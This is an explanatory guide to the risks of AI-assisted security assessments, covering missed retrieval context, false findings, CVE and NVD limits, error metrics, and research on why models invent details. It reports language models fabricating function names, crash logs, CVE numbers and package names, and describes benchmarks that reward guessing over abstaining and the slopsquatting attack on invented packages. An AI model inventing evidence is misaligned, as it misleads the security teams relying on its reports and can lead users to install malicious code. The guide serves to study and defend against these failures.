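# Risks of AI outputs in security assessment: missing context, false findings, outdated results and prompt injection

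## How an AI-assisted security assessment is produced

A security assessment checks how well a system, a network or a set of procedures meets stated security objectives. Companies commission one to find weaknesses before attackers do, to satisfy a regulator or a customer, or to decide what to repair first. Security teams now give part of this work to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. These models can read code and documents and answer in prose, but they can also convincingly describe a weakness that does not exist or miss a real one. Such errors often come from the material people collected for the model to read, or from how a search tool selected from it.

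*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for how assessments work, though it predates these models. It distinguishes three methods. Testing means exercising a system and comparing what it does with what it should do. Examination means reading and inspecting material such as configurations, logs and policies. Interviewing means questioning staff.

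### Four kinds of assessment

In a code review, the assessor reads source code and looks for flaws, often without running it. A penetration test is an attack on a running system with the owner's permission. Automated scanners flag possible weaknesses in bulk, and in triage somebody decides which alerts are real, how serious they are and what to do first. A review of compliance or supplier documents compares policies, certificates and completed questionnaires with a list of requirements.

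These kinds of work rest on different evidence. According to Scarfone and colleagues, testing gives a more accurate picture than reading does, but it can disrupt the system under test and is less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. They add that limited time tends to keep testing narrow, whereas attackers can take as long as they need. Documents describe the intended design, so a policy that requires encrypted backups does not show that the backups are encrypted. Radack (2008) concludes in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, NIST's short summary of the same guidance, that no single technique gives a complete picture and that organisations should combine them. This still applies when assessors use a language model, because a model that reads only documents has no information about the system beyond what they state.

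### How far testing firms use AI

The most specific figures on AI in penetration testing come from a survey by CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits security-testing firms. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports that the survey covered 62 providers in 19 countries. It found that 69% used AI in their penetration testing workflows, or about 43 firms if all 62 answered, and that 76% had increased their use over the past year. The two percentages cannot both describe penetration testing across the whole sample, because only firms that use AI could have increased their use. It is unclear which group the 76% is a share of.

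CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* found that 47% of firms used AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning and enumeration (listing the machines, services and accounts that a target exposes). Only 9%, five or six firms, used autonomous testing by agents, meaning language models that work in steps and can use tools such as file search, a browser or a shell. Typically, a human tester in the survey used a general-purpose chat model to summarise data or draft text, then read the result. Respondents complained of uneven output quality, false confidence and the work of checking outputs, and 85% expected clients to ask about their use of AI. CREST has since added an optional AI module to its accreditation standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026).

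With only 62 firms, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either side of the 69%, and this sample was not random. Simpson (2026), announcing the results for CREST on 31 March, describes the respondents as CREST-accredited organisations. In-house security teams and unaccredited testers may behave differently. The figures are also at least six months old. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training company, concluded in July from 536 responses that security teams had adopted AI faster in 2026 than in any earlier year, although its survey is only in its second year. CREST's shares are therefore more likely to understate present use than to overstate it.

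### From scope to report

Suppose a company runs a payment service with 1,200 source files, 80 policy documents and one cloud account, which holds the rented servers, the databases and the settings that control access to them. An assessment team collects all of this on 1 March.

Scarfone and colleagues' 2008 guide divides an assessment into planning, execution and post-execution. In an AI-assisted assessment, the team agrees the scope during planning and writes the report during post-execution. During execution, it collects a snapshot, retrieves material from it, has the model judge that material, and checks the findings. The guide does not treat retrieval or a model's judgement as separate steps, and many of the new errors arise in them.

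Agreeing the scope produces a written list of the systems, versions, accounts and techniques that the assessment will cover, based on the company's aims, an inventory of its systems and the time available. For the payment service, the list might include all the files and documents, allow read access to the cloud account, and forbid any test that could interrupt payments. The danger at this step is leaving a system out. If refunds run on a contractor's server that is missing from the inventory, later steps will not cover it, however capable the model is.

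The team next uses its access to the agreed systems to take a dated snapshot, a copy of the target's code, configuration and documents at one moment. The snapshot may be incomplete, for instance because the team's account lacked permission to open one folder and the export skipped it without a warning. It can also become outdated. If a developer replaces the login code after the snapshot is taken, every statement about the login in the finished report describes code that the company no longer runs. The snapshot can also contain text that the model will treat as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. In a penetration test, the tester works on a live system that may change during the test, so the team relies on a dated log of each action instead of a snapshot.

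A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and 1,200 files and 80 documents may not fit. A retrieval step therefore searches the snapshot for material relevant to a question, such as whether one customer can refund another customer's payment, and gives the model perhaps a dozen files to read. The error to expect at this step is missing context. If the search does not return the file containing the permission check, the refund function appears unprotected and the model may report a flaw that does not exist. The search may also miss the only file that contains a real flaw, which the model then fails to report.

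The model then receives the selected material with an instruction and produces draft findings. A finding is a claim that a particular weakness exists in a particular place, usually with evidence and a severity rating. The model also draws on what it learned in training, which may be out of date. It may hallucinate, for example by inventing a function name or log entry that has no basis in the supplied material or in reality. It may also describe a harmless flaw as dangerous, or read code with a dangerous flaw and call it safe. When the model works as an agent, it reads a file, decides what to search for next and reads again, so an early misreading can affect everything it looks at afterwards.

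During checking, reviewers sort the draft findings into confirmed, rejected and unresolved. A reviewer may trace the code by hand or write a reproducer, an input or script that triggers the claimed flaw so that others can see it. Reviewers can mistakenly accept a fluent but false finding or dismiss a true one that the model explained badly. Reviewing the list of findings, however carefully, does not reveal vulnerabilities that are missing from it, so checking can greatly reduce the number of false findings and still leave every missed vulnerability undetected.

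The last step is writing the report. Its inputs are the confirmed findings, the scope and the date of the snapshot, and it sets out causes, severities and recommended repairs. The typical error is claiming more than the work supports. For example, "the model found no flaw in the files it read" becomes "the payment service has no flaws", and the date and the excluded systems are left out. Reporting is the most common use of AI in CREST's figures, so a model will write some of these sentences too, and it can change a version number or a severity that the testers had right.

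The steps come in the same order in all four kinds of assessment, but the material differs. In alert triage, the snapshot is a batch of scanner alerts plus any information about the affected machines, and the serious mistake is to close a real alert as noise. In document review, the model may find the right sentence in one of the 80 policies and still be wrong about the service, because the cloud account does not follow the policy.

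### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Whether a finding is correct depends on both whether the code is faulty and whether the fault affects security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Conditions without a security impact should not count as vulnerabilities, so a flaw that has no such impact is only a bug.

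Suppose the payment service crashes when a monthly statement contains a negative total. If only the company's own accountant can produce such a statement, and the crash only closes the accountant's window, this is a bug. If any customer can send a negative total through the public website and make the service unavailable to everyone, it is a vulnerability. The faulty line of code may be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing who can reach it and what happens when it fails. That information is often in another file or in the cloud settings.

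The same rules settle some cases that a model would find hard to judge from code alone. An insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change from the default by an authorised user should not. Physical attacks generally don't count unless the product has a specific feature, claim or policy that defends against them. If a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, the bodies that assign vulnerability numbers should agree.

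### CVE records, severity scores and the NVD

Those numbers belong to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, founded in 1999 and maintained by the non-profit MITRE with sponsorship from the US government. A CVE record is a public, numbered entry that describes a claimed vulnerability in a product. Software suppliers, researchers and other authorised organisations assign the numbers. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that each entry must include the type of vulnerability, the vendor and the affected code. A CVE number does not prove that a flaw is real, because unsuitable entries receive the tag REJECTED, and entries whose validity the vendor or another authority challenges may receive the tag DISPUTED.

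The lack of a CVE number also doesn't prove that software is safe. Under the CVE Program's rules, products that were never publicly available should not receive CVE numbers. The payment service's 1,200 files are private code, so a search of CVE records can find flaws in the public libraries they use but not in the code the company wrote. Cloud providers also often fix flaws found by AI without requesting a number, according to research by Google's threat intelligence group reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

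Many records come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that the score is not a measure of risk. The base score describes the flaw itself, not where a particular company uses the software. NIST's practice has also been to assume the worst when a supplier withholds details, so a flaw with nothing published about it can score 10.0. A critical flaw in a library function that the payment service never calls may be less urgent than a medium one on its login page. The Google group's data show how much severity and risk can differ. In 2026 it observed attackers using about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year, though the true share may be higher because some use may go unobserved.

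The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, adds severity scores, weakness types and lists of affected versions to CVE records. It aimed to do this for every record until 15 April 2026, when NIST ended the policy after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use, software that the federal government uses, and a class of critical software. Other records still appear in the database, but NIST marks them as lowest priority. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. NIST moved unprocessed records from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled".

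For the payment service, a flaw in a little-used library may therefore have a public record but no list of affected versions from the NVD, and a tool that relies on such lists will find no match. The volume of new records remains high, with more than 67,000 CVE records appearing in 2026 by 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST had asked for public comment on rebuilding the database for AI-powered research.

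### Counting the errors

Four measures describe how often an assessment is wrong. Suppose 30 of the payment service's 1,200 files contain a vulnerability, and a model asked about every file flags 60.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable files | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Safe files | 36 | 1,134 | 1,170 |
| Total | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the model reports as vulnerable, 36 of 1,170, or 3.1%. The false negative rate is the share of vulnerable items that it misses, 6 of 30, or 20%. Recall is the share of vulnerable items that it reports, the remaining 24 of 30, or 80%. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, 24 of 60, or 40%.

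A false positive rate of 3.1% sounds excellent, yet most of the findings in this example are wrong. The reason is that safe files vastly outnumber vulnerable ones, so a small error rate among them still produces more false findings than there are true ones. If *p* is the share of files that are vulnerable, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *R* × *p* / (*R* × *p* + *F* × (1 − *p*)).

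With *p* at 2.5%, as in the table, precision is 40%. On a test set in which half the files are vulnerable, the same model's precision rises to 96%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of vulnerable items in the test set. The unit of counting also matters, because one file can contain several flaws, and a penetration test has no obvious number of "safe items" from which to calculate a false positive rate.

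In a real assessment, the team can calculate precision by checking the 60 flagged files, but it cannot calculate recall because it does not know that 30 files are vulnerable. The six that the model missed are among the 1,140 unflagged files, which nobody has a reason to open. Researchers who want to measure recall have to use code whose vulnerabilities they already know.

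## Context that retrieval misses

How the assessment tool searches the snapshot affects whether the model reads the file that would change its answer. The two main methods are similarity search and agent search.

### Similarity search and agent search

To prepare for similarity search, a program splits every file into passages, often a few hundred words long. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program stores these vectors in an index. When the assessor asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the program returns the *k* passages whose vectors are nearest to it, where *k* is a number the team sets, such as 10. The language model then uses those passages to answer.

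Agent search needs no index. The agent lists the folders, searches the files for a name or phrase with a tool such as grep, opens the files that match, and follows the code to the functions it calls and the functions that call it. It repeats this until it can answer or runs out of steps. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of 13 coding agents, eight search by keyword and only one offers the model a similarity search. *CTRAG* (2026), a system that checks companies' audit documents against regulatory controls, instead retrieves passages and adjusts the number it retrieves, *k*, as it goes.

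Retrieval that splits files into passages can separate a function from the lines that restrict who may call it, and it can return a passage that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. An agent reads whole files and can match exact names, but it finds only what its search terms match, and long search results soon fill its context window.

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity search with agent search on 720 questions about 15 Python projects, using four language models. Similarity search produced a correct answer 65.2% of the time and agent search 46.2%. Much of that gap comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, where the difference was 49.6 percentage points. For the other three, it averaged about 9. Each correct answer also cost less than half as much with similarity search.

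The agents in this experiment also handed the searching to a second agent, which returned only a summary. That hand-off caused 41.8% of their failures, usually without visible signs of trouble, so the result partly reflects delegation. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, SWE-Explore, in which agents that explored the code located the relevant lines better than classical retrieval did. The experiment used fixed copies of the projects, which favours an index because it cannot go out of date. A security snapshot is also a fixed copy, so that condition carries over to assessments, but the questions were about how code works rather than whether it is safe.

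The failures matter more to a security team than the ranking. In 53.6% of the failed answers with similarity search, the agent never found the right file. In 17.1% it read the right file but misunderstood it, and in 14.9% it said the code in question did not exist. Many security findings depend on the same kind of claim that something is absent, such as "There is no input check."

### Four places where context is lost

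The model may miss a passage because the team never collected it, for instance because the team's account could not open a folder. Systems outside the agreed scope are a different problem, since nobody meant to collect them. The team may also have collected a file but not indexed it, which often happens to scanned documents, screenshots, compiled programs and files that the build process generates. Agents that search with ripgrep, a common search tool, can miss files in a similar way, because it skips hidden files, binary files and anything on the project's ignore list by default. An indexed passage may rank too low for the search to return it. Even when the model receives the passage, it may overlook it in a long input.

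An assessor can tell these apart by taking a passage that should have changed the answer and looking for it in the logs.

| Where the passage was lost | What the logs show | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never collected | The file is not in the list of collected files | Fix the access and collect again |
| Collected, not indexed | The file is in the list, but the index holds no text from it | Convert the file to text |
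| Indexed, ranked too low | The index holds the passage, but its rank is below the cut-off | Raise *k*, search by name, follow the calls |
| Supplied, overlooked | The text sent to the model contains the passage, but the answer ignores it | Ask again with a shorter input |

This works only if the team keeps a list of collected files, the indexing log with its errors, the ranking well beyond the first *k* results, and the exact text the model received. With an agent, the team needs a record of every command, its output and every file opened, and the failure corresponding to "ranked too low" is "never opened". The exact text matters because some tools cut off retrieved passages to save space. In a study of whole projects, Li and colleagues attribute 14.6% of false positives to truncated context.

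An assessor cannot fully determine from logs why a model ignored a passage. A useful test is to ask the question again with only that passage and the code it concerns. If the model answers correctly, the long input was probably the cause. If it still gets the answer wrong, it has misjudged the passage, and better retrieval won't help.

*ContextBench* (2026) applies this kind of tracing to 1,136 programming tasks from 66 projects. Experts marked the code needed for each task, and the benchmark records every region of code that an agent opens and compares it with the marked code. On a subset of 500 tasks, four models from 2025 opened between 59% and 72% of the necessary files, but only 31% to 61% of the necessary lines. The agents also left some of what they had retrieved unused in the final repair, and a measure of that loss ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 to 0.44 for Devstral 2. The tasks were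 ordinary software repairs, so the numbers may differ for security work, but an assessment team can use the same method.

In a real assessment, nobody has marked the necessary passages. But before it starts, a team can write and run perhaps 20 test questions whose supporting passages it already knows. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, automates similar checks. It tests whether the search returned a complete set of evidence, whether that set was still in the final input, and whether the documents were current on the date of the decision. If the records are insufficient, it returns "unknown" instead of a score.

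### A check in another file and an exception to a policy

Customers of the payment service can download a monthly statement by sending its file name. A shared module first inspects every web request and rejects any file name that contains a slash. The download function then adds the name to a folder path and opens the file. Read alone, the function looks as if it would let a customer send a name that leads to another folder and receive somebody else's data.

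The assessor asks whether the download function validates file names, with *k* set to 12. The top results all mention statements, downloads or file names. The shared module that contains the check uses words such as "request", "field" and "pattern", and it ranks 31st. The model therefore does not receive the check and reports a serious flaw that does not exist. The assessor can see from the log that the module is in the index but outside the top 12, so the fault is in the ranking.

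Two benchmarks measure this mismatch between similar text and useful text. In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), the relevant file is the one an agent needs next, whether or not it resembles the query. *CORE-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that embedding models performed much worse at finding the context an agent needs in a whole project than at traditional code search. Further training on such tasks improved the models considerably.

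An agent might find the shared module by looking up what calls the download function. Even then, the assessor needs not only the check but also the download function, the route by which web requests reach it, and the production setting that turns the check on. If the input omits that setting, the model may make the opposite mistake and assume a check is active when the company has disabled it.

In the second example, according to company policy, every administrator uses multi-factor login, meaning a password plus a second proof such as a code from a phone. An exception register allows two administrator accounts to log in with a password alone until December. The assessor asks whether all administrators use multi-factor login, with *k* set to 5. The policy ranks first, followed by last year's version, the staff handbook, some training slides and a customer questionnaire, which all repeat the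 same sentence. The register, which lists the exception as "legacy token, two ops accounts", ranks 19th. The model's answer is that the company meets the requirement, with an accurate quote from the policy.

If the register were a scanned image, it might not be ranked at all, and raising *k* would not help. The log would show that the file was collected but none of its text was indexed.

The false finding about statements is easier to catch than the wrongly passed control, because the developer who receives the finding will probably object and point to the shared module. Nobody has a reason to object to a pass. Before passing any control, the team can search again for words such as "exception", "waiver" and "exempt". It can also compare the policy with the cloud account's own list of administrators and their login settings, which would reveal the two accounts even if no register existed.

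### Recall at k

Recall at *k* is the share of the passages needed to answer a question that appear among the first *k* search results. If the question about statements needs four passages and the top 10 results include three, recall at 10 is 75%. The recall of an assessment is a separate measure that counts vulnerabilities.

A high average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the search returns each of the four passages with probability 0.9. If the four retrievals are independent, it returns all of them with probability

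0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

or about 66% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, the model has incomplete evidence. To have all four passages 90% of the time, the search would need to return each one with a probability of about 0.974.

The retrievals are often not independent. Passages from the same file or with the same vocabulary tend to appear together, and if all four always appeared together, the chance of retrieving all four would be 90%. Passages can also displace one another from the *k* results. If no search missed more than one of the four, the chance would fall to 60%. When an agent uses each passage to find the next, an early miss can put the rest out of reach. For example, an agent that never opens the route may never learn the name of the shared module.

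Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, tested retrieval on 231 questions about Korean research-funding rules. The answers often depend on several linked documents. Plain similarity search had a recall at 10 of 55.9%, but it returned all the necessary articles for only 38.5% of the questions. On the 57 hardest questions, which combined conditions with features such as references across documents, recall at 10 was 35.0%, and the search returned all the necessary articles for three of them (5.3%).

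Ju and Lee's method, which follows citations from one document to another, raised this to six of the 57. On simple questions that needed a single article, plain similarity search succeeded 85.4% of the time, and on a separate set about US health privacy rules its recall was 90%. So retrieval gets worse when the answer depends on links and exceptions, as it does with the exception register, but it isn't poor for compliance documents in general. A language model wrote most of the Korean questions from 56 real ones, so the proportion of hard questions is weak evidence of what a compliance team would ask.

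Results also vary with the search tool. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports tests on the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial centre. A small embedding model's recall at 10 rose from 25.6% to 77.4% after the researchers adapted the system to regulatory text. BM25, an older method that ranks passages by shared keywords, reached 67.8%, well above the unadapted model. In Ju and Lee's Korean tests, however, BM25 scored 34.8%, well behind similarity search. A team therefore can't choose a method from published scores alone and should test the options on its own documents.

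Better retrieval does not always produce better judgements. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about AI policy documents. Additional training improved several of its search scores but did not reliably improve its answers. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports a related problem in checking five confidentiality agreements against company policies. In nearly every test, paragraphs that a language model chose for their legal purpose worked better than paragraphs chosen by similarity, but the simpler systems still reported far too many violations. Once a model has the right clause, it still has to decide whether the clause satisfies the policy.

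### How much surrounding code helps: the Antaeus study

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context from the wider project helps a model find real vulnerabilities. The test used 35 C and C++ projects, each with a confirmed flaw that either let users do something they should not or exposed sensitive information. Such flaws are often missing checks, so nothing in the function itself looks wrong.

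In libvirt, which manages virtual machines, a public function set how long the software would wait for a reply from a machine. Similar functions rejected users with read-only access, but this one did not, so a read-only user could set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the service. Every line of the function was correct, and the evidence of the flaw was in how the rest of the project handled read-only users.

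The Antaeus system first uses keyword filters and an agent's ranking to cut 186,859 candidate functions to 6,112, keeping all 35 vulnerable ones. These totals combine two passes, one for each type of flaw. For each remaining function, the model receives the project code that the function calls directly, the definitions it uses, and a summary of the project's purpose, users, protected resources, outputs and exposed interfaces. The model lists the sensitive operations and the conditions that would make them safe, then marks any condition that the code does not meet. A last step discards unmet conditions that recur across many similar operations in the same project, since these probably reflect the project's normal practice.

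Armillotta and colleagues compared this with the same models reading single functions, and with agents that explored the project themselves. They ran each set-up three times. They counted a vulnerability as found if any run located it and gave the right reason, but reported false findings as an average per run.

| Model and set-up | Found, of 35 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, project context | 20 | 1,732 |
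| Opus 4.7, single functions | 9 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7, agent exploring freely | 5 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7, agent given the ranked functions | 13 | 1,060 |
| GPT-5.4, project context | 14 | 3,606 |
| GPT-5.4, single functions | 8 | 5,516 |

With project context, Opus 4.7 found 12 vulnerabilities that it missed in the single-function test, and missed one that it found there. A difference that lopsided is unlikely to be chance. For GPT-5.4 the numbers were eight and two, which is weaker evidence. The surrounding code and the project summary both contributed. With Opus 4.7, the full system found 20 vulnerabilities, compared with 13 without the surrounding code and 11 without the project summary. The full system also found 20 with the newer Opus 4.8.

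Context was less effective at reducing false findings. Before the last step removed recurring findings, Opus 4.7 produced 2,309 false findings with project context, more than it produced from single functions. Even the final list contained about 87 false findings for every vulnerability found, a precision of roughly 1%. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because nobody audited the projects for other flaws, so some of the "false" findings could be real.

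Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training ended, so a model might recognise one from memory. GPT-5.4 found the libvirt flaw, which dates from 2020, from the single function in all three runs. Seven of the 35 vulnerabilities became public after March 2026, too late for any of the models to have learned about them. Of these seven, Opus 4.7 found four with project context and one without, while GPT-5.4 found two with context and three without. Seven cases are too few to be conclusive, but they make the overall advantage of context less certain than the headline result suggests.

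The study covers two types of flaw in two closely related programming languages. The authors built the system, chose its prompts and judged which findings matched the known vulnerabilities, so independent replication would be valuable. The system follows calls only one level deep and could miss a check further away. The study's results are good evidence that a model reading one function at a time will miss access-control flaws, but much weaker evidence that more context makes the remaining findings trustworthy.

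### Whether larger context windows solve the problem

Larger context windows, often expected to make retrieval unnecessary, can prevent some of these omissions when the collection is small. If the whole snapshot of 80 policies fits, nobody has to choose passages, and the input will include the exception register even though it shares few words with the question. However, the team must still have collected the register and converted it to text, and the model can still miss one line among 80 documents.

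The evidence on whether models notice such things is mixed. *LEAPS* (2026), a benchmark published this month, tests models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments). Recall stayed fairly steady as the input grew, which supports the case for larger windows. But the models got worse at tracking something through a series of changes, because one missed step spoils the result. Finding the exception register mainly requires recall, while following a customer's file name through the route, the check and the download function seems more like tracking. Longer inputs may therefore help document reviews more than code reviews.

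In other tests, models lost accuracy even on questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the longer length, though one model lost none. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents did not contain. Some of the largest accuracy losses, more than 25 points, came from Llama 3 models that are now old, so current models may do better than the median suggests.

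Failure to find the right passage among many others may not fully explain these losses. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. The experiments covered only five models and four tasks, but they suggest that supplying the right evidence is not enough if it comes with too much other text.

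*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) compared giving GPT-4o whole documents with giving it retrieved passages. The full documents raised its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, while the retrieved passages raised it by 11.9. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably make better use of the full text. Retrieval worked best with seven passages of 700 words and did markedly worse with only three passages or with much shorter ones.

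The size of a codebase still limits how much of it a model can read at once. At 2,000 tokens per file, the payment service's 1,200 files come to 2.4 million tokens, nearly 19 times the longest input in the *LEAPS* tests. The Antaeus system used about 16,500 input tokens for each function it examined, compared with 1,100 when the same model read functions alone. The agents in that study had access to every file but found fewer vulnerabilities than Antaeus, largely because they examined less of the code.

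For the payment service, a sensible use of a larger window is to raise *k* so that the shared module, ranked 31st, reaches the model. The team can then recheck each draft finding with a shorter input containing only the relevant function, its callers and the checks identified in the first pass. The experiments on input length support this second step because shortening the input recovered some of the lost performance, although the shortening method tested suits only some tasks.

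## Invented evidence and fabricated vulnerability records

A model that never receives the file it needs can still write a complete finding and may invent any of its details, including the function name, line number and crash log. Public vulnerability records can also be fabricated, so a model that quotes them correctly may still report a flaw that never existed.

### Why models make unsupported statements

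Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which teaches it what plausible text looks like. Developers then train it to give useful and truthful answers, and they compare versions by their scores on standard tests. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that both stages encourage models to make things up. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

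Their main result on pretraining relates writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text and half are random false ones. The model's own probabilities decide the answers, so a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

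rate of false output ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − *δ*,

where *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. For a question about somebody's birthday, there are 364 false dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about half a percentage point. If the model misjudged 10% of the test and *δ* were one point, at least 18.5% of its answers about birthdays would be false. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

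Birthdays are hard for language models to learn because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. CVE numbers are similar, since nothing about a flaw determines its number and a minor record may appear in very few places. Models learn the grammar of a programming language well because it is regular, so an invented function call usually looks like correct code.

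The result applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues attribute the inventions that remain after further training to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 40% sure of a function name gains 0.4 points on average by guessing. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 1.4 points on average (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3), and the model would do better to abstain. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes an answer worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where a software repair either passes its tests or fails.

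The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment with 4,326 short factual questions and four models from 2025. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the question included the scoring rule, a version of the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the method, all four models scored below zero with a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The experiment did not measure how often the same models invent evidence in a code review.

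Later work agrees that incentives matter but disagrees about how much changing them can help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading makes hallucination worse but argues that basic limits and flawed data make some of it inevitable. Kalai and colleagues dispute the general claim of inevitability by pointing out that a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Such a system would be of little use in a security assessment, where most questions are new, so in practice a team has to decide how many questions the model may leave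 unanswered.

Another objection, from *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 result extends, counts as fact anything that belongs to the source of the training text. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from false ones, but its proof assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Vulnerability databases also contain false statements, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to make the problem worse.

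Retrieval reduces invention, but the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing useful. Judging a tool by how many findings it produces can add to that incentive. An assessment team can reduce it by telling the model that "the supplied files do not settle this" is an acceptable answer and by counting such answers separately from mistakes.

### What models invent and how to check it

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. His talk about false reports, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, describes made-up function names and false alarms about ordinary C functions such as strcpy, which copies text. The table lists these and other details a model may invent, with a first check for each.

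| Detail | Quick check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Search for the exact name in the version that the finding names | The function exists but is safe |
| Line number | Open the file at that line | The line exists but has nothing to do with the claim |
| Crash log | Run the supplied input on the same version and compare the output | The crash is real but harmless |
| CVE number | Look up the record and compare its product, versions and status | The record itself is false |
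| Package name in a proposed fix | Look it up in the official registry without installing it | An attacker has registered the name |
| Quotation from a policy | Search for the exact words in the collected document | The document is out of date, or an exception applies |

Real evidence can fail a check. An exact search for a quotation can fail because of a line break or a badly scanned page, and a function that seems to be missing may belong to a library outside the code snapshot.

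Package names need particular care because a developer who installs a package suggested by a model runs somebody else's code. A package is software that developers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. An attacker can ask models for code, note the packages they invent, and register malicious software under those names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

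*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models in April 2026 on nearly 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers did not exist at the time. An earlier study of 2024 models had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so only the highest rates have fallen much. At the 2026 rates, a set of proposed repairs naming 30 packages would have a 67% to 79% chance of including at least one invented name, assuming the errors are independent. The five models worked without search tools, and stronger models now exist, so a current agent that can consult the package registry should do better.

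All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one of them can reach users of several companies' models. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. At least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

A registry lookup can also reject a correct name, because a package's install name can differ from the name used to load it in code. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of an image-processing package that Python programmers install as "opencv-python" but load as "cv2". Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such names as inventions, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. Raj and Sahu's tool matches the two kinds of name,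 checks that the package exists, and then uses ten features of its name and registry entry to judge whether it looks suspicious.

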